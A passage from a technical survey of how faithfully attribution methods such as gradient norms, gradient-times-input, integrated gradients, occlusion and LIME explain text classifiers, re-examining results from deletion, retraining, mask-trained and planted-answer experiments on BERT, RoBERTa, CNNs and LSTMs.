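The paper's formula subtracts the masked performance from the original performance, which would make a larger area better. According to the caption of the results table, a smaller area is better, and only the caption fits the numbers. On the tweets, the CNN starts at an F1 of 0.73 (F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1). If LIME's 65.8 meant an average drop of 0.658, the masked CNN would average about 0.07, far below the 0.23 that an untrained CNN scores.

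The gradient norm and the norm of gradient-times-input beat every other row in all nine columns, and their results are close. The norm of gradient-times-input is ahead in six columns, usually by less than the variation between training runs.

On film reviews, neither norm does better than random on BERT. The gradient norm scores 49.1, with a standard deviation of 9.2 across the five runs, and random scores 49.3. BERT scores 0.86 on these reviews before masking and an untrained BERT scores 0.33, so even random masking soon destroys most of the trained model's performance. The masks themselves may be lowering performance, because the model wasn't trained on half-masked reviews.

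The row labelled "mean" is standard gradient-times-input, which did badly on all three architectures. On e-SNLI it trails the gradient norm by 19 points on BERT, 13 on the CNN and 11 on the LSTM. On the tweets the gap is largest on the CNN, at 29 points. The CNN and the LSTM have no layer normalization, so layer normalization can't be the only reason gradient-times-input does badly.

### Why the signed scores did badly

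Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean smooths out differences because it averages so many values, while the L2 norm amplifies them. Some results fit this explanation. On e-SNLI, the LSTM uses 100 numbers per word, the CNN 300 and BERT 768, and the gap between the mean and the L2 norm of gradient-times-input grows in the same order, from 12 to 16 to 20 points. But on the tweets, the gap is larger for the CNN (29 points) than for BERT (18).

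The plain gradient is a problem for this explanation, because its mean averages just as many values yet scores within 0.6 points of its L2 norm in all nine columns, not only for BERT on e-SNLI. This fits the earlier suspicion that the study averaged absolute values. The attribution library Captum returns absolute gradients by default for the method it calls Saliency, which is also the study's name for the plain gradient. The study doesn't confirm that it used this default, but another of its results also suggests that it averaged absolute values.

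That result concerns guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that blocks negative values wherever they pass through a ReLU. BERT uses a smoother function in place of ReLUs, so guided backpropagation should leave its gradient unchanged. Consistent with this, both methods scored 38.01 on e-SNLI with the L2 norm, with the same standard deviation. Their scores with the mean should also match, but guided backpropagation scored 53.4 and the plain gradient 38.0. Taking absolute values for only one of the two methods would explain the difference. If so, the harm comes from letting positive and negative values cancel, not from averaging itself.

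Cancellation is a fair objection to taking the mean of a plain gradient, but a weaker one to gradient-times-input, where the signed sum estimates the effect of removing the token. Occlusion measures that effect directly, without averaging gradients, and it did just as badly.

The rows with poor results in the table are exactly those with signed scores. Keeping the sign might therefore explain the poor results, although signed scores should have an advantage in this test because they rank only supporting words at the top.

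In several columns, the signed methods did worse than uninformative scores should. On BERT and the film reviews, occlusion scored 69.0, worse than random's 49.3 by much more than the variation between runs. On the tweets, the CNN kept on average about 90% of its original F1 when the researchers masked LIME's top words first. F1 should stay that high only if the least important words are masked first. The other three signed methods in the table scored similarly in that column, between 61 and 65, so a fault in any single method is unlikely to be the cause.

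The study's comparison with human annotations adds to the doubt. It uses mean average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every word the annotators marked above every unmarked one. For the CNN on the tweets, Shapley sampling scored 0.789, ahead of the norm of gradient-times-input at 0.774 and far above random at 0.573. In the deletion test, the same two methods scored 64.7 and 35.9 respectively. The two tests need not rank methods the same way, but Shapley sampling evidently ranked many of the words that express the sentiment near the top, and it would be strange if deleting them hardly affected a sentiment classifier.

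A mix-up over classes would explain all of this. If the test ranked words by their support for a class the model didn't predict, signed methods would mask the evidence against the prediction first and leave the evidence for it in place. The norms would suffer much less, because a word that strongly affects one class usually affects the others too. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers, and checking the study's code could confirm or refute it. Until someone does, the comparison between the two norms is more trustworthy than the poor results for occlusion, LIME and the dot product. Later experiments also found that occlusion does better on models trained on masked text.

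### Whether CNNs are explained most faithfully

In Atanasova and colleagues' table, the CNN has the lowest area for six of the nine explanation methods on e-SNLI, four on the tweets and none on the reviews, where the LSTM is lowest for all nine. These results are weaker than their claim that the CNN has the best faithfulness for seven of the nine methods. They suggest that the CNN's simple architecture makes it easier to explain.

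Comparing areas between classifiers is misleading because a more accurate classifier's curve starts higher. The LSTM's F1 on the film reviews is 0.57, so its area would be 57 if masking had no effect. That is still lower than occlusion's area on either of the other two classifiers.

A fairer comparison measures performance relative to guessing. We can use the F1 of an untrained BERT as the guessing level, which is 0.17 on e-SNLI and the tweets and 0.33 on the reviews. For the gradient norm, the average share of each classifier's advantage over guessing that remained after masking is shown below, and lower is again better.

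| Dataset | BERT: F1 before masking | Advantage left | CNN: F1 before masking | Advantage left | LSTM: F1 before masking | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.89 | 29% | 0.77 | 29% | 0.79 | 34% |
| Tweets | 0.78 | 36% | 0.73 | 33% | 0.73 | 36% |
| Film reviews | 0.86 | 30% | 0.77 | 36% | 0.57 | 12% |

The CNN is now level with BERT on e-SNLI, slightly ahead on the tweets and last on the reviews. The LSTM barely beats guessing, so almost any masking might erase its small advantage, which makes its 12% less impressive.

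The study also gives only one random score per dataset, listed above the results for BERT. If that score came from BERT, it can't show whether a method beat chance on the CNN or the LSTM, because masking text lowers some classifiers' performance more than others'.

### LIME does better in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues tested the gradient and LIME a year earlier and got the opposite order. On five of ERASER's seven datasets, their classifier passes the text through BERT, then an LSTM, then an attention layer. The other two datasets have documents too long for BERT, so they used GloVe vectors instead. They did not test gradient-times-input, IG or occlusion.

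| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: gradient | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
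| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME beats the gradient on both measures on six of the seven datasets. The exception is Evidence Inference, where the classifier's F1 is only 0.43. DeYoung and colleagues note that the methods score nearly the same on these measures when the underlying model is poor.

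On every dataset, removing the words with the largest gradients tends to hurt the model's predictions more than removing random words (comprehensiveness). But on BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E, keeping only those words preserves the predictions less well than keeping random words (sufficiency).

Both studies use e-SNLI, but their results on it differ sharply. LIME has more than twice the gradient's comprehensiveness in ERASER, yet on BERT it trails the gradient norm by 10 points in Atanasova and colleagues' test. The studies' measures differ in ways that could matter. ERASER measures the probability of the predicted class and stops after removing half the tokens, whereas Atanasova and colleagues measure task performance until every token is gone. Comprehensiveness also favors methods that pick only words that support the prediction, as LIME does with its signed scores. But picking those words should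 help LIME in Atanasova and colleagues' test too, so the ERASER result is another reason to doubt that test's poor results for signed methods.

ERASER's scores also require some caution. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to game the benchmark that, in one case, raised the gradient's comprehensiveness score from 0.15 to 0.61 without changing the classifier's performance on the task.

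### A near tie on a simpler network

An earlier comparison had already found that signed scores can work very well. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) tested the signed gradient, word omission (occlusion by deleting the word) and LIME. One dataset contains film reviews, and the other contains newsgroup posts to be classified as about Christianity or atheism. The classifiers were logistic regression (a linear model) and a neural network with 512 hidden units. Each word enters the classifier as a single number, so its gradient needs no aggregation.

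Nguyen used two deletion measures. One is the average fall in the predicted class's probability as the top ten words go one by one, where higher is better. The other is the share of words that have to go before the prediction changes, where lower is better. The neural network gave these results:

| Method | Fall in probability: newsgroups | Reviews | Words deleted to change the prediction: newsgroups | Reviews |
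|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.011 | 0.008 | 88.8% | 68.4% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.128 | 0.213 | 53.3% | 19.7% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.139 | 0.243 | 25.9% | 6.6% |
| Omission | 0.142 | 0.244 | 26.6% | 6.4% |
| Signed gradient | 0.142 | 0.244 | 22.3% | 6.4% |

The gradient and omission perform almost equally well, as they should in theory for a nearly linear network. They differ noticeably only on the newsgroups, where changing the prediction requires deleting more than a fifth of the words. Omission does slightly better over the first ten words, but the gradient needs fewer deletions to change the prediction. Omission scores each word with all the others present, so its scores may be less reliable after many words have been deleted. Ancona and colleagues similarly found that occlusion performed worse as they removed larger sets of features.

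The signs of the gradient scores were also informative. When Nguyen deleted the words that were scored as evidence against the prediction, the model became more confident, whereas deleting random words made it slightly less confident.

LIME's result depends heavily on the number of samples it uses. With 500 samples, changing the prediction required deleting about 20% of a review, and with 5,000 it required deleting only 6.6%. If a comparison gives LIME too few samples, particularly on long texts, its results reflect the sample count as much as the method.

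Nguyen also found that confident predictions take more deletions to overturn. On the film reviews, the correlation between the network's confidence and the number of deletions was 0.81 for the gradient. This is another reason not to compare deletion scores between classifiers, since the scores may differ only because one classifier is more confident.

These results come from models that treat a text as a collection of separate words. They show that signed gradients and omission can both rank words well when context matters little, but BERT and LSTMs are built to use context.

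### Newer comparisons and integrated gradients

Like the study by Atanasova and colleagues, ERASER and Nguyen's study left out IG. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 cover IG or a related method on BERT-type models, but they add little to the ranking.

In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared IG with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. The comparison used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on SST-2 sentences. Kancharla rated IG the most reliable of the three, but ran no deletion test. The paper judged faithfulness by inspecting whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which is closer to measuring plausibility.

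*B-cos LM* (2025) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency on fine-tuned BERT. It compares explanations from a modified BERT, designed to be easier to explain, with those from existing methods, including gradient-times-input, Shapley sampling, LIME and sequential IG. Sequential IG gives the same token scores as occlusion with the mask token, so its results are weak evidence about standard IG.

Researchers who propose a new method also have an interest in the outcome. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to produce explanations and report that it beats existing methods overall on ten faithfulness metrics. Part of its training maximizes the correlation between the summed scores of a set of tokens and the change in output when that set is removed. Several of the ten metrics measure the same correlation, so a good result on them is expected and is little evidence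 of how the older methods compare.

Guo and colleagues prove that a single set of scores is the best possible on all ten metrics if it has the highest correlation for every collection of token sets. Such scores don't always exist. In the earlier example $\min(1, a + b) + 0.3c$, with all three tokens at 1, deleting $c$ lowers the output more than deleting $b$, so $c$ needs a higher score than $b$. But deleting $a$ and $b$ together lowers it more than deleting $a$ and $c$, so $b$ needs a higher score than $c$.

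*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applied comprehensiveness and sufficiency to IG, the plain gradient and gradient-times-input on BERT and the newer ModernBERT. It tested whether the two measures detect when a method favors particular words or positions regardless of what the model used. The plain gradient showed this bias most strongly on a dataset built around punctuation marks, but neither measure singled it out. Sufficiency was 0.00 for the gradient and for other methods too. IG scored at most 0.01 on either measure, and gradient-times-input at most 0.04.

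## Retraining after deletion and training on masked text

Partly deleted text can confuse a model, so researchers either retrain the model after each deletion or train it on masked text beforehand. On transformers, the gradient norm ranks above gradient-times-input under both approaches. The results for IG differ between the two, and only the experiments on mask-trained models included occlusion.

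### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a retraining test for image classifiers called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use an attribution method to score every pixel of the training and test images, then replace the highest-scoring fraction in each image with an average value. They train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls further than it does after replacing random pixels, the method has identified information useful for the task.

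On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the original network is 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cuts this to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reaches 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

Hooker and colleagues tested raw gradients, IG and guided backpropagation on three image datasets. All three methods seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining, none identified important pixels better than random selection. Squaring the scores, which discards their signs, made them slightly better than random. These rankings are weak evidence about text, because adjacent pixels are often redundant in a way that adjacent words are not. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR.

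Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the label. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly even when the 12 uninformative features were deleted first, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until informative features were deleted.

The same example shows how retraining changes what the test measures. All 16 features share one source of random noise. In a two-feature version, the first feature would be signal plus noise and the second would be the noise alone. A good linear model would subtract the second from the first, so its output would depend heavily on a feature that carries no information about the label by itself. The formula for the 16-feature data implies that the original model uses the 12 "uninformative" features in this way. A retrained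 model can cancel the noise by combining the 4 informative features instead, so ROAR counts the other 12 as unimportant, which is reasonable as a description of the data but wrong about the original model.

### Redundant clues

ROAR can also underrate a faithful method when a text contains the same information twice. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate this with a ten-token film review: "The movie is great . I really liked it ." Suppose the model relies on "great" and ignores "liked". A faithful method ranks "great" first and has no reason to rank "liked" second. In the example, ROAR masks "great" and then "movie", but the retrained model can still infer the sentiment from "liked". Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful method scores poorly. A poor result under ROAR can therefore mean either that the method is unfaithful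 or that the data are redundant.

Their repair, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores after every round:

1. Train a model and score the tokens of every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens, and keep them masked from then on.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and record its performance.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, and return to step 2.

After "great" is removed, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method now ranks "liked" first and the next round removes it. Recursive ROAR, unlike ROAR, produced the same curve as the ideal deletion order on the 16-feature data when a linear model's weights were used as the scores. On long, real hospital records labelled for diabetes, the gradient norm and gradient-times-input beat random deletion only under Recursive ROAR.

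### A single score from the curves

Madsen and colleagues summarize each curve as a relative area between curves, or RACU. Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the performance when the method chooses the tokens, and $b_i$ the performance when chance does. The last step, $I$, masks everything. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}.$$

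The score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the performance on fully masked text. Higher scores are better, and a method that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

For example, suppose that masking 0%, 50% and 100% of the tokens at random gives accuracies of 90, 70 and 50, while masking them in a method's order gives 90, 55 and 50. The numerator is 7.5 and the denominator is 20, so RACU is 37.5%. Even an order that lowered accuracy to 50 at the halfway point would score only 50%, because both curves start at the same accuracy. With steps of 10% and a random curve that falls steadily, the maximum score is about 90%.

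### Results on RoBERTa and an LSTM

Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer on eight datasets, with five random seeds each. SST and IMDB contain film reviews, and SNLI contains sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI. Anemia and Diabetes contain hospital records averaging more than 2,200 words, which RoBERTa cuts off at 512 tokens. The three bAbI datasets contain artificial stories with questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences of the story.

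The study's gradient norm differs slightly from the usual one. Like Denil and colleagues, it treats each word as an on/off variable, but it takes the derivative for every word in the vocabulary at each position and computes the L2 norm of those derivatives. Gradient-times-input keeps only the derivative for the word that is present, which is the usual dot product. IG uses a zero baseline and 50 steps. A follow-up, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024), lists these gradient-times-input and IG results among its unsigned scores, so the rankings evidently ignored signs.

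| Dataset | RoBERTa: gradient norm | Gradient-times-input | IG | LSTM: gradient norm | Gradient-times-input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Anemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
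| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

On RoBERTa, the gradient norm scores higher than gradient-times-input on all eight datasets. The 95% confidence intervals overlap only on Anemia, Diabetes and bAbI-3, where results varied widely between seeds. On Anemia, for instance, the interval for gradient-times-input runs from −14 to 31.5.

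On the LSTM, gradient-times-input and the gradient norm each lead on four datasets. Gradient-times-input is clearly ahead on the film reviews, and the gradient norm is clearly ahead on SNLI, Diabetes and bAbI-3. This suggests that layer normalization is a more likely reason than saturation for gradient-times-input's poor results on transformers, although the LSTM and the transformer differ in many other ways.

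The gradient norm's failure with the LSTM on film reviews also fits the theory. Its IMDB score is 3.1, with an interval from −0.2 to 5.5, so it may be no better than chance. A sentiment model that mostly adds up separate words resembles the earlier classifier that averages its embeddings, for which the gradient norm can't rank tokens at all.

IG scores highest on both film-review datasets for both models. With RoBERTa, its lead is larger than the uncertainty. On IMDB, for example, its interval is 33.4 to 37.5, compared with 23.4 to 28.5 for the gradient norm. IG also scores highest on SNLI with RoBERTa. But it scores lowest on all three bAbI datasets for both models, and on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa its whole interval is below zero (−77 to −9.9).

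These opposite results make an overall average misleading. On RoBERTa, the gradient norm averages about 42 across the eight datasets, gradient-times-input 33 and IG 28. Without the three artificial bAbI datasets, IG rises to 33 and the gradient norm falls to 36.

The two negative scores on SNLI reflect small differences in performance, because the researchers masked only one sentence of each pair and the other is a good predictor by itself. The LSTM's performance was 78% on the full pairs and 67% with the first sentence fully masked. IG's score of −13.9 therefore means an average difference of at most about 1.5 percentage points from random masking.

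The LSTM's attention weights scored higher than all three gradient methods on five of the eight datasets and required almost no extra computation. IG takes about 50 times the computation of a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that this is rarely worthwhile. The sentiment results are the best argument for using IG despite the extra computation.

### The effect of smaller steps and leaked labels

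Removing 10% of the tokens at once can take out a lot of text between updates, so Madsen and colleagues reran the experiment, removing one token per round for up to ten rounds. RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 fell to 30% after they used the gradient norm to remove ten tokens one at a time, compared with 65% after they removed about 30 tokens in a single round.

They say their conclusions still hold, and the best method does still depend on the task and the model. But on the LSTM, IG was the worst method on IMDB and among the best on the bAbI datasets, the opposite of the main results. Ten tokens are only about 5% of an average IMDB review, so the two experiments cover different parts of the ranking. The one-token version is more relevant to someone who shows readers only the top few words.

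Masking can also leak the correct label. For example, if a method correctly ranks "bad" first in negative reviews, the experimenters mask it there. If the word survives in positive reviews such as "not bad at all", its presence identifies a positive review. The retrained model can learn this, and its performance then rises when it should fall. Madsen and colleagues saw this with RoBERTa on bAbI-3, where performance rose slightly at 60% masking. They argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is, but it could still change the ranking if some methods leak more than others.

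Another limit of Recursive ROAR is that it trains a new model in every round. It therefore measures how well a method works for an architecture on a dataset, and can't show whether the highlights from one particular trained model are faithful. A company that wants to check a classifier it has already deployed needs a different test.

### Training one model to handle masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar removed the need to retrain the model after deletion by training it on masked text beforehand. BERT and RoBERTa learn to handle mask tokens during their initial training, but only about 15% of the tokens are masked then, while a deletion test masks up to 100%. The models may also lose this ability when they are trained for a specific task.

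Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of the texts in each training batch intact and masks tokens in the other half, at a rate drawn at random for each text between 0% and 100%. They select the best version of the model on two copies of the validation data, one intact and one masked. The method needs up to about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning.

Training on masked text did not lower average performance on intact text across 16 datasets. On fully masked text, RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the mask-trained models at least matched that guess. Training the larger of two RoBERTa models was unstable on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, failing in up to three of five runs.

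A model that can handle random masks may not handle masks chosen by an attribution method. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar checked this with MaSF, a statistical test from image recognition. They ran the model on randomly masked validation texts and recorded the largest value that each internal dimension took in each text. MaSF measures how extreme the same values are for a test text with its top-ranked tokens masked, then combines the results into one p-value. A p-value below 0.05 marks the masked texts as unlike the training data.

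Only the mask-trained models passed consistently, although a few, including bAbI-2, failed on fully masked text despite normal accuracy there. The researchers acknowledge that tests like this cannot prove that masked texts are familiar to the model, but they can detect clear cases where the texts are not.

The faithfulness test then follows Recursive ROAR but doesn't retrain the model. It masks 10% of the tokens, recomputes the scores with the same model, and repeats. The model never trains on the texts that the attribution method masked, so it can't learn the leaked labels.

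### Occlusion compared with the gradient methods

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also separated signed from unsigned scores. These are the RACU results for the smaller RoBERTa on eight of the datasets. MNLI is another set of sentence pairs, and the task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient-times-input: unsigned | Signed | IG: unsigned | Signed | Occlusion: unsigned | Signed |
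|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 40.4 | 23.5 | −12.2 | 45.3 | 105.6 | 54.9 | 171.3 |
| IMDB | 47.8 | 24.7 | −6.2 | 35.4 | 77.3 | 39.8 | 130.7 |
| SNLI | 62.2 | 44.8 | 9.2 | 62.3 | 113.5 | 73.6 | 186.6 |
| MNLI | 49.6 | 32.0 | 3.5 | 51.3 | 104.3 | 66.7 | 195.7 |
| CoLA | 43.4 | 27.1 | −8.3 | 29.8 | 27.5 | 57.9 | 177.2 |
| Anemia | 62.1 | 43.2 | 25.1 | 52.1 | 161.8 | 49.2 | 165.2 |
| Diabetes | 91.8 | 87.9 | 51.1 | 90.5 | 115.8 | 89.0 | 193.4 |
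| bAbI-3 | 97.3 | 101.2 | 96.7 | 100.9 | 152.5 | 97.0 | 160.5 |

Signed attribution methods can score above 100 because the evidence for the correct label is masked first. The evidence for other labels remains, so the model does worse than it would on fully masked text. Occlusion's score of 171.3 on SST2 therefore doesn't mean it is four times as faithful as the gradient norm, which scores 40.4. Scores can be compared fairly only among signed methods or among unsigned ones.

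Among the signed scores, occlusion beats IG on 15 of the 16 datasets and ties with it on bAbI-2. Occlusion also beats IG with the larger RoBERTa on SST2 (164 against 133) and MNLI (161 against 91).

Without signs, occlusion's advantage is smaller and depends on the text. Occlusion still beats the gradient norm on SST2, SNLI, MNLI and CoLA, which consist of single sentences or sentence pairs. The gradient norm is ahead on the long hospital records and also scores higher on IMDB, though the IMDB intervals overlap. Long documents often repeat their evidence, and occlusion does badly in this saturated case.

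Occlusion also has its usual advantage in deletion tests, since its scores and the test use the same mask token. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar included a beam search that tries many masking orders to find the most damaging one. It scored 187.3 on SST2, not far above signed occlusion, and 261 on BoolQ, below occlusion's 323. Occlusion is evidently very good at predicting the effect of masking on a model that can handle masks. A test that doesn't mask tokens might favor another method.

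The running time of occlusion depends on text length. On SNLI's short sentences, occlusion took 12 minutes per run for the smaller RoBERTa, less than the 21 minutes for IG with 20 steps. On IMDB it took 25 hours, compared with 7 hours for IG and about half an hour for the gradient norm.

### Which gradient results changed

With the smaller RoBERTa, the gradient norm beats unsigned gradient-times-input on 15 of the 16 datasets, all except bAbI-3. It also wins all eight comparisons under Recursive ROAR, so this is the most consistent result about RoBERTa in the two studies.

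Signed gradient-times-input scored below zero on several datasets, which Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call curious because signed IG does well. Layer normalization is a likely explanation. RoBERTa adds a position vector to each word embedding before normalizing, so slightly enlarging the word embedding only increases its weight relative to the position vector. Gradient-times-input measures the effect of that small change, which may have little to do with the effect of removing the word. IG adds up gradients as the word embedding grows from zero to its full size, so it can detect the larger effect of removal.

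IG scored much higher on the bAbI datasets with the mask-trained model than under Recursive ROAR. For RoBERTa, its unsigned score rose from 48.2 to 93.7 on bAbI-1 and from 42.0 to 98.3 on bAbI-2, both slightly above the gradient norm, and from −27.9 to 100.9 on bAbI-3. These new scores are close to the ceiling, so the small differences between methods mean little. But IG's improvement suggests that its earlier failure came from retraining, perhaps through leaked labels, and not from a general weakness on such tasks.

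IG's lead over the gradient norm on IMDB also disappeared, and the two now tie on SNLI. The gradient norm and unsigned IG each lead on roughly half of the 16 datasets. Users who need to know which words support a prediction have a better reason to choose IG, because its signed scores are informative.

The two studies use different models, so some of these changes may come from the mask training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest that training models to handle missing words makes them easier to explain with gradients.

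### Why occlusion did badly on ordinary BERT

Occlusion beats random masking on every dataset in the table above, with or without signs, but it did much worse than random in Atanasova and colleagues' deletion test of BERT on film reviews. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, but no study has varied them one at a time. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not measure faithfulness on models with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for those models. Their claim that mask training makes occlusion more faithful therefore rests on reasoning and on the MaSF results, not on a direct comparison.

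Training on masked text probably helps, because when a mask replaces a word, a model that has never learned to ignore masks reacts to the mask as well as to the missing word. This effect should be modest for a single mask, though, since BERT saw many sentences with a few masks during pretraining. The choice of replacement token could also matter, because occlusion loses some of its built-in advantage if it deletes the word or uses a different replacement from the test.

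Atanasova and colleagues' test also ranked the tokens only once, whereas the test on mask-trained models updates the ranking after every 10% of tokens. With a single ranking, occlusion cannot find the second of two redundant clues, which should hurt it most on long reviews.

All three differences would make occlusion's ranking less accurate and move its result towards random, but none clearly explains a result far below random. Dropping the sign doesn't explain it either, since unsigned occlusion still scored 39.8 on IMDB and 54.9 on SST2.

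If the sign were reversed, the order that gives signed occlusion its very high scores would work against it. This supports the earlier suspicion that Atanasova and colleagues' test mixed up the classes, but the mix-up is still an inference. Rerunning their BERT experiment with occlusion scores for the predicted class would test it directly, without any mask training.

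## Tests with planted answers

Some researchers build texts in which the model must rely on particular tokens, or very probably does, and check whether each method ranks those tokens first. They start with a known answer, whereas in deletion and retraining tests they have to infer which words a model used from what happens when words are removed. The test itself uses only complete texts, although occlusion and LIME still create partly deleted inputs of their own.

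### Spliced documents and verb agreement

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, designed two tests of this kind. The first used Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, and posts from 20 newsgroups. They split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time, then had a trained classifier label each spliced document. If the classifier chose "Middle East politics", the word that the attribution method scored highest should come from a sentence originally in a post on that topic. The measure is the share of documents in which it does.

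In the second test, the model reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", the verb has to agree with "link", so "link" should get the highest score. The sentences are unaltered, and the subject can be many words away from the verb.

Poerner and colleagues tested a CNN, an LSTM, a GRU (a recurrent network like the LSTM but with fewer gates) and two hybrids of a CNN and a recurrent network. They either computed the gradient at the real input or averaged it over 50 points on the path from zero to that input. They then took either its L2 norm or its dot product with the embedding. The dot product with the averaged gradient is IG. The table shows the results for logits, and higher scores are better.

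| Method | Yelp: CNN | GRU | LSTM | Newsgroups: CNN | GRU | LSTM | Verb's subject: GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | .68 | .61 | .67 | .79 | .45 | .25 | .48 | .63 |
| Norm of the averaged gradient | .70 | .71 | .69 | .82 | .58 | .26 | .69 | .68 |
| Gradient-times-input | .86 | .88 | .81 | .89 | .79 | .59 | .81 | .73 |
| IG | .87 | .84 | .85 | .89 | .81 | .60 | .90 | .78 |
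| Occlusion, one word | .61 | .80 | .74 | .82 | .78 | .60 | .91 | .86 |
| Occlusion, seven words | .70 | .92 | .93 | .84 | .78 | .74 | .64 | .63 |
| Random word | .66 | .69 | .70 | .21 | .20 | .22 | .27 | .27 |

The dot product beats the norm in every column, with or without averaging. On Yelp, the gradient norm does no better than a random word. In the grammar test, it does worse than always choosing the word just before the verb, which is the subject about 66% of the time. Poerner and colleagues suspect that the norm fails because it can't separate evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. This weakness matters a lot in spliced documents, which by design contain strong evidence for other classes.

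Gradient-times-input and IG nearly agree on this CNN, as the algebra predicts for CNNs with ReLUs and max-pooling. Their accuracies are within .01 of each other on both datasets. Occlusion differs from them, also as predicted, and on Yelp it is less accurate than picking a word at random.

How well occlusion works also depends on how much text it removes. On the LSTM, removing seven neighbouring words at a time instead of one raises the accuracy on Yelp from .74 to .93. Reviews repeat their verdict, and a wider window can remove several redundant clues at once. The wider window does worse in the grammar test because it can't separate the subject from the words around it.

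IG beats gradient-times-input on all four recurrent models in the grammar test, by as much as .84 to .56 on one of the mixed networks. In the newsgroup test, it hardly improves on gradient-times-input for the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues had attributed the failure there to saturation and expected averaging to fix it. They suggest that 50 steps may be too few.

Using the probability instead of the logit raises the score of gradient-times-input on the Yelp CNN from .86 to .95. The classifiers compute a separate logit for each class, and the probability depends on the difference between the two logits. The probability therefore also reflects evidence against the other class, which the logit for one class can miss.

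The researchers also examined about 20,000 sentences in which the model predicted the wrong number for the verb, and checked whether the top word was a noun with the predicted number. On the GRU, IG succeeded in 54% of these sentences and the gradient norm in 9%, less than the 12% for a random word. All the methods did much worse on these sentences than on correctly predicted ones.

Poerner and colleagues admit that their answer key has errors. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history" the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb, though it isn't a noun. They argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That holds if the errors affect all methods equally, but opposing evidence affects the unsigned norm more than the other methods.

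### Adding and subtracting numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence, a task in which both the position and the size of each contribution are known. Each step has two slots. At two random steps, the first slot holds a number that counts towards the answer. At all other steps, the second slot holds a number the model must ignore. For subtraction, the answer is $n_a - n_b$, so the scores should be $n_a$ for the first number and $-n_b$ for the second.

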